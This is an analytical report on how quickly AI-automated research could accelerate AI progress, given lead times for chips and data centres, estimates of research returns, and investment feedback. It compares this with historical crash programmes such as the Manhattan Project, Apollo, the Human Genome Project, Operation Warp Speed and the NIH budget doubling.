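In 2025 Epoch AI predicted that growth in AI companies' computing power would soon slow, because larger expansions take longer. Its best guess was that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time. A company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once, but a $300 billion expansion may need new chip factories. Investors would also have to wait longer to see whether one expansion had paid off before starting the next. OpenAI's stock of compute would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030 if it kept growing 2.2-fold a year, but around 2035 with the longer lead times.

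OpenAI's compute spending has not slowed its growth so far. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Epoch AI estimated in November that OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (Epoch AI), or grown about 3.3-fold a year.

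Construction hasn't obviously become slower either. Gigawatt data centres take about 2.1 years to build, at the short end of the two to three years that Epoch AI expected. In 2025, Epoch thought Meta's Hyperion data centre would be ready in late 2029 or 2030. It now expects the site to have more than twice the computing power of today's largest data centre by January 2028. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), a satellite survey of 138 US projects, found that build times had fallen by five months among projects that broke ground, so a project stuck waiting for a permit or a power connection would not count.

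The forecast was too pessimistic about 2026, but its reasoning may still prove right later. OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than the world's supply of computing power, largely by taking a bigger share of it. If the two had a fifth of that supply and grew fourfold a year while the total grew threefold, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry builds. To sustain fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, even with better chips. The memory shortage also fits the forecast, because it shows how long the industry can wait for new factories once the existing ones are full.

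### An acceleration that lasts one year

Suppose AI begins to speed up software research on 1 January, the acceleration lasts a year, and better software comes into use within weeks. A gigawatt data centre ordered that day would open two years later, a year after the acceleration ended. The table shows how much of an acceleration is left when each kind of new capacity arrives.

| Response on the first day | One-year acceleration | Two-year acceleration | Four-year acceleration |
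|---|---|---|---|
| Move or rent chips (one month) | 92% | 96% | 98% |
| Buy chips (six months) | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| Build a gigawatt data centre (two years) | none | none | 50% |
| Build a chip factory (four to five years) | none | none | none |

Newly bought chips are available for only the second half of the year, but that half may matter more than its length suggests because progress speeds up over the year. In the case based on Chan and colleagues' estimates, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before, so about 62% of the year's doublings come in the second half.

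Extra spending would, however, add few chips in the first year. Suppose companies double their planned spending on chips at the start of the year and, with a supply elasticity of 0.2, factories ship 12% more chips from July onwards. The world's stock of computing power would have grown about 2.5-fold that year anyway, so by December it would be only about 4.5% larger than planned. With equal weights and σ at 1, research would be about 2% faster by the end of the year. This estimate also assumes there are enough buildings to house the extra chips.

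One company could add computing power much faster than the industry as a whole by taking capacity from others. Anthropic reportedly spent around $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026 and nearly $10 billion in the third. If the company whose research is accelerating is also the leading one, industry-wide figures understate how fast it can turn spending into computing power. The figures also leave out chips that owners move into research from other uses.

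Capacity that companies ordered in advance has a much larger effect than emergency spending. In the same example, planned growth alone would raise research effort by about 58% over the year if labour stayed constant, compared with 2% from the emergency spending. Most of the chips in use in December would be less than a year old, and nearly all of them would depend on buildings and factories that companies had paid for before the acceleration began.

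Buyers have already ordered much of this capacity. SK Hynix has long-term agreements covering more than half of its production for 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). Other reports describe its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029. Micron, a US memory maker, has sold at least $150 billion of memory in advance, and some buyers are paying billions upfront (Faisal (2026), in *AI Ate the Memory Market*).

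Contracts like these mostly decide who gets the memory. They raise the total supply only if they lead suppliers to build more than they otherwise would, which is plausible when a contract lasts five years. They also leave less memory for companies that haven't signed one, so if such a company suddenly needs chips in 2027, supply may respond even less than in the example.

The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic began in October 2025, but METR didn't publish its estimate until November 2026. A gigawatt data centre started in response to that estimate would open around the end of 2028. Companies that had expected such an acceleration could have started building two or three years sooner.

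### Whether AI can shorten the wait

Lead times reflect how people plan, design and build, and AI may change all three. In 2025, Epoch AI called this very speculative but noted that robots could speed up construction and AI systems could improve project designs.

Companies can build data centres faster than they usually do. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus 1, with over 100,000 H100 chips, in 122 days in 2024, when similar projects usually took one to two years. AI agents could do little useful project planning then, so the speed must have come mainly from money, management and a willingness to take risks. If AI planners could help ordinary builders work that way, many data centres might open a year sooner. But Colossus 1 was small by current standards. Colossus 2, which xAI built in stages, has about 15 times as much computing power as that first phase.

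AI has a longer record in chip design. In 2021 Google researchers reported that a learning system could arrange the blocks of a chip in under six hours, work that took engineers months, and Google used it on its own AI chips. Other chip designers dispute how much better it was than existing software. Arranging the blocks is only one step in producing a chip, so speeding it up can save only the time that step takes, a limit known as Amdahl's law. Suppose a new chip takes two years to design and another year to bring into full production. If AI cut all the design work to two months, the chip would still take 14 months.

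Better chip designs let the same factories produce more computing power. If AI doubled the pace at which chips improve, so that performance per dollar rose 2.2-fold a year instead of 1.49-fold, the computing power of each year's chips would grow about 3.7-fold at today's growth in spending. But these gains come in bursts. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. A new design finished halfway through a one-year acceleration would probably reach few data centres before the acceleration ended. AI agents already write better software for existing chips, and that software can go into use the same day.

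Because the waits overlap, AI would have to shorten all the long ones to make much difference within a year. Cutting construction from two years to six months would save only a few months if the power plant still took 20 months. An AI system capable of shortening all these waits would also have to exist before the orders were placed. These limits are less severe over a long acceleration, because AI could help design and build several generations of chips and factories, each of which could speed up work on the next.

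## When research gains and investment keep each other going

Most chips ordered in response to a sudden acceleration in research would arrive more than a year after it began. Over several years, though, faster research could attract more money, the money could buy more chips, and the chips could speed up research again. Whether this cycle accelerates or fades depends on how strongly each step affects the next.

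### Three ways for progress to speed up

Suppose software efficiency normally doubles twice a year, and AI then raises the pace to four doublings a year. The table shows three ways this could continue.

| | One-time jump | Steadily faster pace | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings in the first year | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Doublings in the second year | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Doublings in the third year | 2 | 4 | 9 |
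| Total improvement | about 500-fold | about 4,000-fold | about 500,000-fold |

At the old pace, three years would have brought a 64-fold improvement. If AI raises researchers' output only once, the result is a one-time jump, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner and the pace falls back. To keep up a faster pace, a company usually has to keep adding research effort, for example by buying more chips to run AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems can keep it going without growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute.

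Because the three paths are identical in the first year, METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 fits any of them. Even a pace that kept rising for years would not prove that the acceleration was self-sustaining, because companies might also be adding staff and chips faster.

### The test for software alone

If AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed, progress accelerates when r, the return to research effort, is above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains this condition with imaginary AI researchers who improve software by writing papers.

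At first the chips can run only one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. The next doubling needs more papers, because the easy ideas have been used, but there are now twice as many researchers to write them.

| Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes | r |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.6 |
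| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 |

Progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last. In the bottom row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into eight months. Real progress would stop short of that, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, however good the software is. As software approached that limit, r would fall below 1 and eventually to zero, but nobody knows how far away the limit is.

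Progress can still be fast for a while when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and software efficiency first doubles in a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software becomes about 30 times as efficient in ten months.

Eth and Davidson suggest that people could keep growth at a constant rate by limiting research when it felt too fast and loosening the limits when it felt too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed restrictions during the COVID pandemic. Without such intervention, constant growth would seem to require r to be exactly 1, which is unlikely.

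### What the estimates of r are based on

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing past improvements in software with the growth of human research effort. Eth and Davidson collected such estimates from Epoch AI. The central estimate for the efficiency of image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, the central estimates ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

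These figures mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training, as well as entirely new abilities. Eth and Davidson thought each omission could plausibly double r, so they raised their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips but an AI workforce with a fixed number of chips would not. Both adjustments are judgements, and they are about as large as the differences between the estimates.

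Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimated r for three fields of AI. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, then fitted the law of progress to estimates of how fast the field's software had improved. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 3.2. Chan and colleagues give the intervals for the other two fields as 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision and 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), both of which include values well below 1.

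Counting papers misses research that spills over from other fields. Language models, for example, use residual connections, a design feature that came largely from computer vision. The output data are also limited. Ho and Whitfill had only average rates of improvement, so they had to assume that software had progressed at a constant pace.

They therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and compute between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute spending about 3.7-fold. If compute has a weight of two thirds and labour one third, combined research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold, which puts r at 0.96. This measure leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would raise r.

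With the same weights, r would have to exceed about 3, rather than 1, if the number of experiments stayed fixed while AI labour grew. Chan and colleagues point out that the estimates of r may also be too high. Software and computing power grew together, so some of the progress that researchers credit to better ideas may have been possible only because they had more chips. But Chan and colleagues also note that a more capable AI researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones, in which case the feedback would be stronger than one would predict from r.

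Newer estimates are also close to 1. Tadepalli estimated a return of 1.07 for the efficiency of running AI. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, which makes the return exactly 1. They list other estimates of software progress, from 2.5-fold a year for frontier pretraining to tenfold for all improvements together. If inputs tripled each year, these rates would give returns of 0.8 and 2.1.

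Research inputs may now be growing faster than that. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If software progress has not sped up to match, the return is below 1. On this evidence, r could easily be above or below the threshold.

### How close AI research was to the threshold

People still did part of the research in 2026, so Cunningham and colleagues asked how much a better model raises research productivity. They measured capability with Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, on which one extra point takes roughly 15% more effective compute. If the return to research is 1, the feedback sustains itself only when each point also makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI was helping engineers, they estimated a gain of about 9% per point since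 coding agents appeared.

The estimate is rough, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. It also came out two months before METR's assessment of Anthropic. In the same month, Chan and colleagues likewise concluded that AI's help had not reached the threshold but was probably getting closer.

Feedback below the threshold can still give a company a large and lasting speed-up. At 9% per point, each improvement in software leads to a second about 60% as large as the first, then a third about 36% as large as the first, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 times the original improvement. If the outside inputs kept growing as before, software progress would settle at about 2.5 times its pace without the feedback. The multiple would be five at 12% per point and fifteen at 14%.

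### Why r does not determine the speed

When AI does all the research, each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(λ−β), where λ reflects duplicated work and β reflects ideas getting harder to find. The ratio r = λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on λ−β.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues do.

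| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.4 | 76% | 17 months |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 87% | 31 months |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 93% | 5 years |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 100% | never |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 107% | never |

The top two rows have the same r, but one takes almost twice as long as the other to reach a tenfold pace. Past data provide little evidence about which is more realistic, because when software and research effort both grow steadily, the ratio of their growth rates determines r but not λ and β separately.

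Near the threshold, the exact value of r also matters less in the early years than people often assume. With β at 0.5, a thousandfold improvement in software takes 34 months if λ is 0.6 and 63 months if λ is 0.4. The first case leads to an explosion and the second to a slowdown, but both produce the thousandfold improvement within about five years.

After the 17 months that Chan and colleagues calculated for the top row, progress that takes a year at today's speed would take about five weeks. Those 17 months begin only when AI does all AI research. From then on, λ and β must keep their values while software improves several hundredfold, and the effective workforce must grow in proportion to software quality. Nothing else can slow progress, including a shortage of chips or data, long training runs, or Trammell's limit on how much research can happen at once.

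Their λ of 1.40 is another strong assumption, since Tadepalli allows at most 1. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be just below 1 and progress would never accelerate. If β also fell enough to keep r at 1.4, reaching the tenfold pace would take 23 months.

Chan and colleagues may assume too slow a starting pace. They use today's rate of software progress, but a company that had just automated its research would have far more researchers than it has now. Eth and Davidson guess that efficiency might double every month or two at that point. If the first doubling took one month, the times in the table would all shrink by a factor of 4.5, so with r at 1.2, progress would speed up another tenfold in just over a year.

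*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that the time it takes to develop a new model could become the main limit on the speed of progress for companies that already do a great deal of research. It also finds that the growing difficulty of research can later end a period of acceleration. A company could shorten the development cycle by accepting a smaller improvement in ability. In an example from Eth and Davidson, researchers make training 30 times as efficient, then use the gain to train a system with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time.

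### Software, chip designs and revenue

If the supply of chips stopped growing, any further AI progress would have to come from software. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) assumes that about half of recent AI progress came from using more compute. If so, software would have to improve twice as fast to keep overall progress at its present pace.

In practice companies will keep adding chips, and better AI can increase the supply by improving chip designs or by earning money to buy more chips. The table shows roughly how long each kind of feedback takes, based on lead times in 2025 and 2026.

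| Feedback | What has to happen | Time for one round |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | AI finds improvements and the company puts them to use | weeks, or three months or more if it has to train a new model |
| Better chip designs | AI improves a design, then factories make the chip and data centres install it | about three years |
| More chips from revenue | Better models earn more money and the company buys chips | six months for an order, two years for a large data centre, four to five years for a chip factory |

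Feedback through chip designs is slow but may be strong. Eth and Davidson report an earlier estimate by Davidson that the cost of computing power halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending on hardware. For the graphics chips used in AI, the figure was about five between 2006 and 2022. They think both figures may be somewhat too high, but even half of the lower figure would exceed most estimates of r for software. AI might not achieve such returns by itself, because chip research also needs laboratories, test production and new manufacturing equipment.

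The revenue feedback is already under way. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has typically grown about threefold a year, and faster at Anthropic. But outside investors fund most of the companies' spending. This speeds up the feedback, because investors can pay for chips as soon as they expect better models to make money. It also makes the feedback more fragile, because investors who lose confidence can stop paying while the models are still improving.

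### How much investment would tip the balance

Suppose that software gets 1% better and the company eventually acquires θ% more chips as a result. If twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, progress accelerates when

r × (1 + θ) > 1

With r at 0.8, software progress on a fixed set of chips would slow down. But if each 1% improvement in software brings in more than 0.25% more chips, progress accelerates. That threshold rises to 0.67% with r at 0.6, and to 1.5% with r at 0.4. Investment can therefore sustain an acceleration that software alone could not, but it has to respond much more strongly to software improvements when r is low.

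There is no good estimate of θ. Software efficiency and the supply of computing power have both recently grown about two- to threefold a year, but that doesn't mean θ is 1, because companies would have bought many of the chips even if software had stopped improving.

Growth in chips matters even when it doesn't respond to AI progress. Suppose λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, so that r is 0.8, and the company's chips grow 2.5-fold every year whatever happens to its software. The time software efficiency takes to double then shrinks instead of growing, from 4.5 months to about 2.6 months after five years, and would never fall below about 2.3 months. This acceleration isn't self-sustaining and would fade if the company stopped adding chips.

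The condition on θ does not account for timing. Suppose better software raises a company's revenue at once, but the extra chips need a new data centre. For the first two years the company has only its existing chips and those already on order, so progress could slow before the extra capacity arrives. An observer might then wrongly conclude that the feedback is too weak.

Money could also run out. If the four largest cloud companies kept raising their capital spending by 70% a year, they would spend about $6 trillion in 2030, roughly a fifth of what the US economy produces today. Long before then, lenders and shareholders would want matching profits. For the whole industry to keep growing this fast, AI would have to make the wider economy grow much faster too.

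### Models in which investment responds

Tom Davidson built an early formal model of these links in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In the model, the effective compute used to train the largest AI system determines which tasks AI can do. As AI takes over more tasks, it speeds up software and chip research, and investors who notice its growing value spend more on computing. Davidson's central estimate was that AI would go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years.

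That result depends heavily on the increase in effective compute needed for the last 80% of tasks. Davidson's best guess was an increase of about 10,000 times, but he had little evidence for it. If the true figure were much larger, the transition could take many years even with the same feedback. Davidson published the model before AI agents did much research, so he could not check it against their effects inside AI companies.

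Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) gives investors a larger role. It combines a compute-based model of AI development with a model of the whole economy. An imaginary decision-maker divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research, while allowing for the extra cost of expanding quickly. More effective compute lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest. With the standard settings, the best plan was to spend trillions of dollars a year on AI immediately, far more than companies were spending.

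This follows largely from two assumptions: that enough compute will eventually let AI do nearly all work, which makes early investment extremely valuable, and that the decision-maker knows this in advance. Real investors don't know whether AI will become that capable, and competitors might take much of the profit if it did. The gap between GATE's plan and actual spending could mean that investors were missing an enormous opportunity, or that they had good reasons to doubt the model's assumptions.

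Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study what happens when research in one part of the economy makes research elsewhere more productive. Better software can help engineers design chips, for example, and better chips help researchers improve software. Higher output also pays for more research in every field. Growth becomes explosive when these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

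In a simplified case with two fields, suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises monthly progress in software by 0.7% and in chips by 0.4%. Suppose also that a 1% improvement in chips raises monthly progress in chips by 0.7% and in software by 0.4%. Neither field can sustain a constant percentage growth rate alone, because a technology that is 1% better needs 1% more progress each month to keep growing at the same rate, and its own improvement adds only 0.7%. But when both fields improve by 1%, each makes 1.1% more progress, so growth in both accelerates.

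The same reasoning applies to companies that learn from one another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that shared improvements can make AI research as a whole self-amplifying even if no single company's research is. Measurements inside one company could therefore understate the feedback across the industry, although secrecy between companies would weaken that feedback.

In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other fields, growth becomes infinite within six years. That cannot literally happen, so the date marks when the equations stop being believable. They also find that growth still becomes infinite when people have to do some tasks, as long as AI takes over those tasks fast enough.

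The speed of automation outside software therefore matters a lot, and it is harder to predict than progress in coding. The economic feedback also depends on how readily extra output can be turned into extra computing power. When Cunningham and colleagues apply the same approach to AI, they assume that 1% more output raises the rate at which chips accumulate by 1%. Chip factories take so long to build that, within six years, companies could respond to the acceleration with only one round of new ones.

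## What government crash programmes did to the pace of progress

The lead times for chips and data centres reflect ordinary business conditions. Governments have sometimes tried to shorten such waits with crash programmes, which are large, sudden increases in spending meant to reach a technical goal much sooner than normal funding would. These programmes give some idea of how much faster research can go when speed matters more than money.

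The table covers four famous programmes and one harder case, the doubling of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) budget. The NIH is the main public funder of medical research in the US. GDP is the country's total economic output.

| Programme | Main constraint | Yearly spending at its height, share of US GDP | Time for spending to become capacity | Time to the main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
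| Manhattan Project | enriched uranium and plutonium | 0.4% | 14 months for the first uranium plant | 2½ years |
| Apollo | design and testing of rockets and spacecraft | 0.4% | about 4 years to build up the staff | 8 years |
| Human Genome Project | sequencing machines | under 0.01% | about a year, once better machines existed | 13 years |
| Operation Warp Speed | vaccine trials and production | about 0.1% | months | 7 months |
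| NIH doubling | experienced researchers | about 0.2% | several years to train a scientist | no clear acceleration |

### Building the plants before finishing the research

Physicists knew in outline how an atomic bomb would work before the Manhattan Project began in 1942, but they lacked the material to build one. A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. The alternative was plutonium, which the project would have to make in nuclear reactors.

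In May 1942 the scientific leaders of the US atomic bomb project could not tell which of three ways to separate uranium-235 and one way to make plutonium was best, so they recommended pursuing all four at once (Gosling 2010, *The Manhattan Project*). In November they dropped the centrifuge method, because its test machines kept breaking, and decided to take the other three straight to full scale. On 1 December General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works, a day before physicists in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

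Such haste caused trouble. Builders broke ground on the electromagnetic separation plant in Tennessee in February 1943, and Groves wanted the first of its "racetracks" of magnets running by July. The first racetrack started up that autumn, but its magnet coils short-circuited because of rust and sediment in the cooling oil. The first four racetracks did not run together until April 1944, four months late, and produced much less than planned. A pilot plant would probably have revealed these faults, but building one would have taken time.

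At the gaseous diffusion plant, research was the bottleneck. Workers were putting up a building half a mile long before anyone could make a good enough barrier, a membrane with millions of microscopic holes per square inch. Groves eventually combined the enrichment methods, using partly enriched uranium from one plant as the raw material for another. In September 1944 he added a process the navy had developed separately. He gave the contractor 90 days to get 2,142 separation columns running, when the navy's own plant had 100.

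The Manhattan Project's first bomb test took place in July 1945, close to the date its leaders had considered the earliest possible when they assessed it in December 1942. The project cost $2.2 billion, about 15 times the original estimate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, calculates that about 80% of the money went on plants to produce bomb material and only 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

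Nobody knows how long an ordinary programme would have taken to build the bomb. Germany, where chemists had discovered fission in 1938, was hardly nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the start. Wellerstein thinks the German programme's failure to reach industrial production mattered more than any gaps in its physics. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Both countries had suffered far more from the war than the US, so the comparison is rough, but the American crash programme probably saved several years.

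An unlimited supply of free physicists would have helped most with problems like the barrier. They could also have improved the plants' output, as Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley did by repeatedly redesigning the electromagnetic equipment so that each tank could separate more uranium. Physicists could have done much less about the shortages of copper, electronic tubes and skilled workers, although the army did replace some copper with almost 15,000 tons of silver borrowed from the US Treasury.

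### Apollo's peak and what followed

Apollo, the programme that landed Americans on the Moon, required more design work and took longer. Congress agreed to fund it in 1961, and the first landing came in July 1969. NASA's staff grew from roughly 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 in 1964, and Apollo's funding rose tenfold in its first few years (Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*).

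Apollo spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the total at $25.8 billion, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. It explains that costs in such projects usually peak early, while engineers are solving the hard problems, and credits much of Apollo's success to having enough money at that stage. The Planetary Society campaigns for space funding, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the early peak in spending is consistent with it.

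The fast pace did not last. Spending fell steeply after its peak, and people last walked on the Moon in December 1972. NASA sent 21 robotic missions to the Moon in seven years to prepare for the astronauts, then none for nearly two decades. Apollo therefore looks like a one-time jump in the pace of lunar exploration. The government had little reason to keep paying once the programme had met its fixed goal.

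NASA has funded Artemis, its current programme to return to the Moon, more slowly than it funded Apollo, which allows a rough comparison. Dreier expects Artemis to have cost about $105 billion by its first landing, planned for 2028, compared with $290 billion for Apollo by the same point. Artemis would then have taken about eleven years, so Apollo cost nearly three times as much and took about a quarter less time. The actual cost of the extra speed was probably different, because Artemis can buy from a commercial space industry that did not exist in the 1960s and can build on lessons from Apollo.

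### The race to sequence the genome

The Human Genome Project was much smaller. It began in 1990 with a plan to spend $3 billion over 15 years to read the three billion chemical letters of human DNA. Its main constraint was sequencing capacity, the number of letters laboratories could read in a day. By 1998, halfway through the schedule, the project had finished well under a tenth of the genome.

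In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and a maker of sequencing machines announced a private company, soon named Celera, to sequence the human genome in three years for about $300 million. The public project then moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003. It also set an earlier target for a rough draft, which it later moved up to 2000. In about 15 months, the share of the genome in the public draft rose from roughly 10% to over 90%. The two groups announced their drafts together in June 2000.

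Celera and the public project could quickly turn money into sequencing capacity because they could buy a new generation of machines and run them side by side, without first having to build a new kind of factory. Reading one stretch of DNA does not depend on the result of reading another, so twice as many machines can read about twice as much. The equivalent in AI research is a large batch of small, independent experiments.

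The race's contribution is harder to estimate. Both groups got the new machines at about the same time, and the public project would presumably have bought some even without a rival. A draft was also an easier goal than a finished sequence. The project declared the sequence complete in April 2003, two years ahead of the original schedule, though scientists didn't fill the last gaps until 2022. If the original schedule was realistic, the race and the new machines together saved about two years.

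The race also shifted early funding towards a draft with gaps. Many biologists could start using this draft, so they benefited sooner than the two-year gain suggests. A company trying to speed up AI research might similarly release an adequate model early instead of waiting for a better one.

### Trials that still took months

Developing a vaccine typically takes ten years or more, according to *COVID-19* (2020), a report by the GAO, the US government's spending watchdog. Operation Warp Speed began in May 2020 and committed roughly $18 billion that year to vaccines and other measures against COVID-19. US regulators authorised the first two vaccines that December.

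Companies normally finish one phase of vaccine trials before starting the next, and they avoid large-scale production until they know the vaccine works. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how companies in the programme instead combined or overlapped some phases and began large-scale manufacturing during the trials. The programme also chose vaccines that worked in different ways, so they were less likely to all fail for the same reason. By mid-October 2020, it had announced support for six vaccines.

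Suppose a vaccine's trials take seven months and preparing a factory takes nine. Doses are ready after 16 months if the factory work waits for the trials, but after nine if both start together. If the vaccine has a one-in-three chance of failing, starting together carries the same chance of wasting the factory. A government can accept that risk more easily than a company, because the benefit of ending an epidemic early is far larger than any company's profit.

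Larger trials could speed up vaccine testing only to a point. A trial has to continue until enough volunteers have caught the disease to compare those who got the vaccine with those who didn't, and a larger trial reaches that number sooner. The trial of Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine had about 43,000 volunteers and needed only 170 cases for its final result. But the two doses were three weeks apart, and regulators wanted at least half the volunteers observed for two months after the second dose. Those steps took eleven or twelve weeks regardless of the number of volunteers.

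The ten-year baseline makes the programme look faster than it was. Vaccine developers normally spend much of that time raising money, recruiting volunteers and waiting for regulators. Scientists had also worked on mRNA vaccines and related coronaviruses for years before 2020. Pfizer took no federal money to develop its vaccine, so it might have finished nearly as soon without the programme, although it did have a large advance order. There is a stronger case that the programme sped up production, but doses were still scarce for months after the first authorisation.

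AI companies take a similar risk when they order data centres before they know how much their research will speed up. Extra people can't shorten a long training run, just as they can't shorten the wait after the second dose in a vaccine trial.

### Why doubling a research budget achieved less

Between 1998 and 2003, the NIH's budget rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion, an increase of 66% after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research. In *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008), the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen found little sign of a matching rise in research. The number of biomedical papers from US laboratories kept growing steadily, but not much faster than before. Biology and medicine received a larger share of the money for basic research but did not produce a larger share of US scientific papers.

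This evidence is weaker than it seems, because papers can appear years after a grant and counting them does not measure their importance. Freeman and Van Reenen think the data suggest that a slower rise in funding would have achieved more, but they say it is difficult to know.

They attribute the disappointing result to adjustment costs, which tend to rise more than proportionally with the speed of an expansion. Economists often assume that these costs grow with the square of each year's increase. If so, spreading the same expansion over ten years instead of five halves the total adjustment cost, because each year's increase is half as large and costs a quarter as much. Research has high adjustment costs compared with other kinds of investment, partly because training people takes so long.

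The worst problems came when the growth stopped. Suppose 5% of a field's researchers retire or leave each year while its budget grows by 10% a year. Its laboratories need to hire about 15% of their workforce every year. If the budget then stays flat, they need to hire only 5%, so two thirds of the openings disappear.

The NIH's budget stopped growing, and by 2007 its real value had fallen by about 11%. The agency made 20% fewer new awards in 2006 than in 2003, but researchers sent in more proposals because each was less likely to succeed. By 2007 they were writing about two for every grant they won. Much of the harm fell on young scientists whom laboratories had taken on during the boom.

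Extra research money can also raise pay instead of producing more research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that federal R&D spending significantly raised scientists' wages, especially those of physicists and aeronautical engineers. Most R&D spending is on salaries, and the number of scientists responds slowly to higher pay. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what public R&D money achieves may be 30–50% too high. Higher wages also make research more expensive for companies that receive no public money, so they do less of it.

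Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) adds that the study covered 1968 to 1994, when much federal R&D money went to defence. Civil, mining, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not get the same pay rises, which makes it more likely that federal money caused the rises. The column overstates the finding in concluding that most of the money went into salaries instead of extra research. In his summary, Goolsbee claims only "a significant fraction".

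Higher prices probably explain only a small part of the NIH's result. The gap between the nominal and real increases implies that research costs rose by 16–20% over the five years, against about 13% for consumer prices. Laboratories did hire many more people, particularly postdoctoral researchers. The weak response in papers suggests that new staff took time to become productive, or that the laboratories needed something else more.

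AIs that do research would avoid much of this, because new copies don't need years of study and a company can stop running them later without ending anyone's career. But the problem Goolsbee identified could reappear in the market for chips, where sudden demand also mostly raises prices at first.

### How well the comparison fits AI

People tend to remember the crash programmes that worked, which makes such programmes look more reliable than they are. Gross and Sampat (2022) point out that those who want to repeat America's wartime research effort often cite the Manhattan Project, which was only one of dozens of programmes that began under the same government office.

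US energy research in the 1970s is a counterexample. Between 1975 and 1980, the government spent about $7 billion a year on it (in 2008 dollars), the same as Apollo's yearly average. The Congressional Research Service reports that people generally regard this effort as less successful than Apollo. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which supported large projects that industry thought too risky, closed in 1986 after energy prices fell and it lost political support.

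The Congressional Research Service thinks the programmes' goals explain much of the difference in their results. The Manhattan Project had to produce a bomb and Apollo had to land people on the Moon, and in both cases the government was the customer. The energy programme had to make energy cleaner, cheaper and more secure, and its results had to appeal to private buyers. AI has done better than synthetic fuels at attracting private buyers, since its developers already have many paying customers. Even so, the energy programme's failures are a reason to expect less from a sudden rise in AI spending than the Manhattan Project and Apollo would suggest.

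Another objection is that the famous programmes were mostly engineering, because scientists already understood the basic principles. This is largely true of Apollo, but less so of the Manhattan Project. When Groves ordered the plutonium works, nobody had achieved a chain reaction, and in July 1943 Los Alamos warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as previously estimated. The project had a definite target but still needed a good deal of research to reach it.

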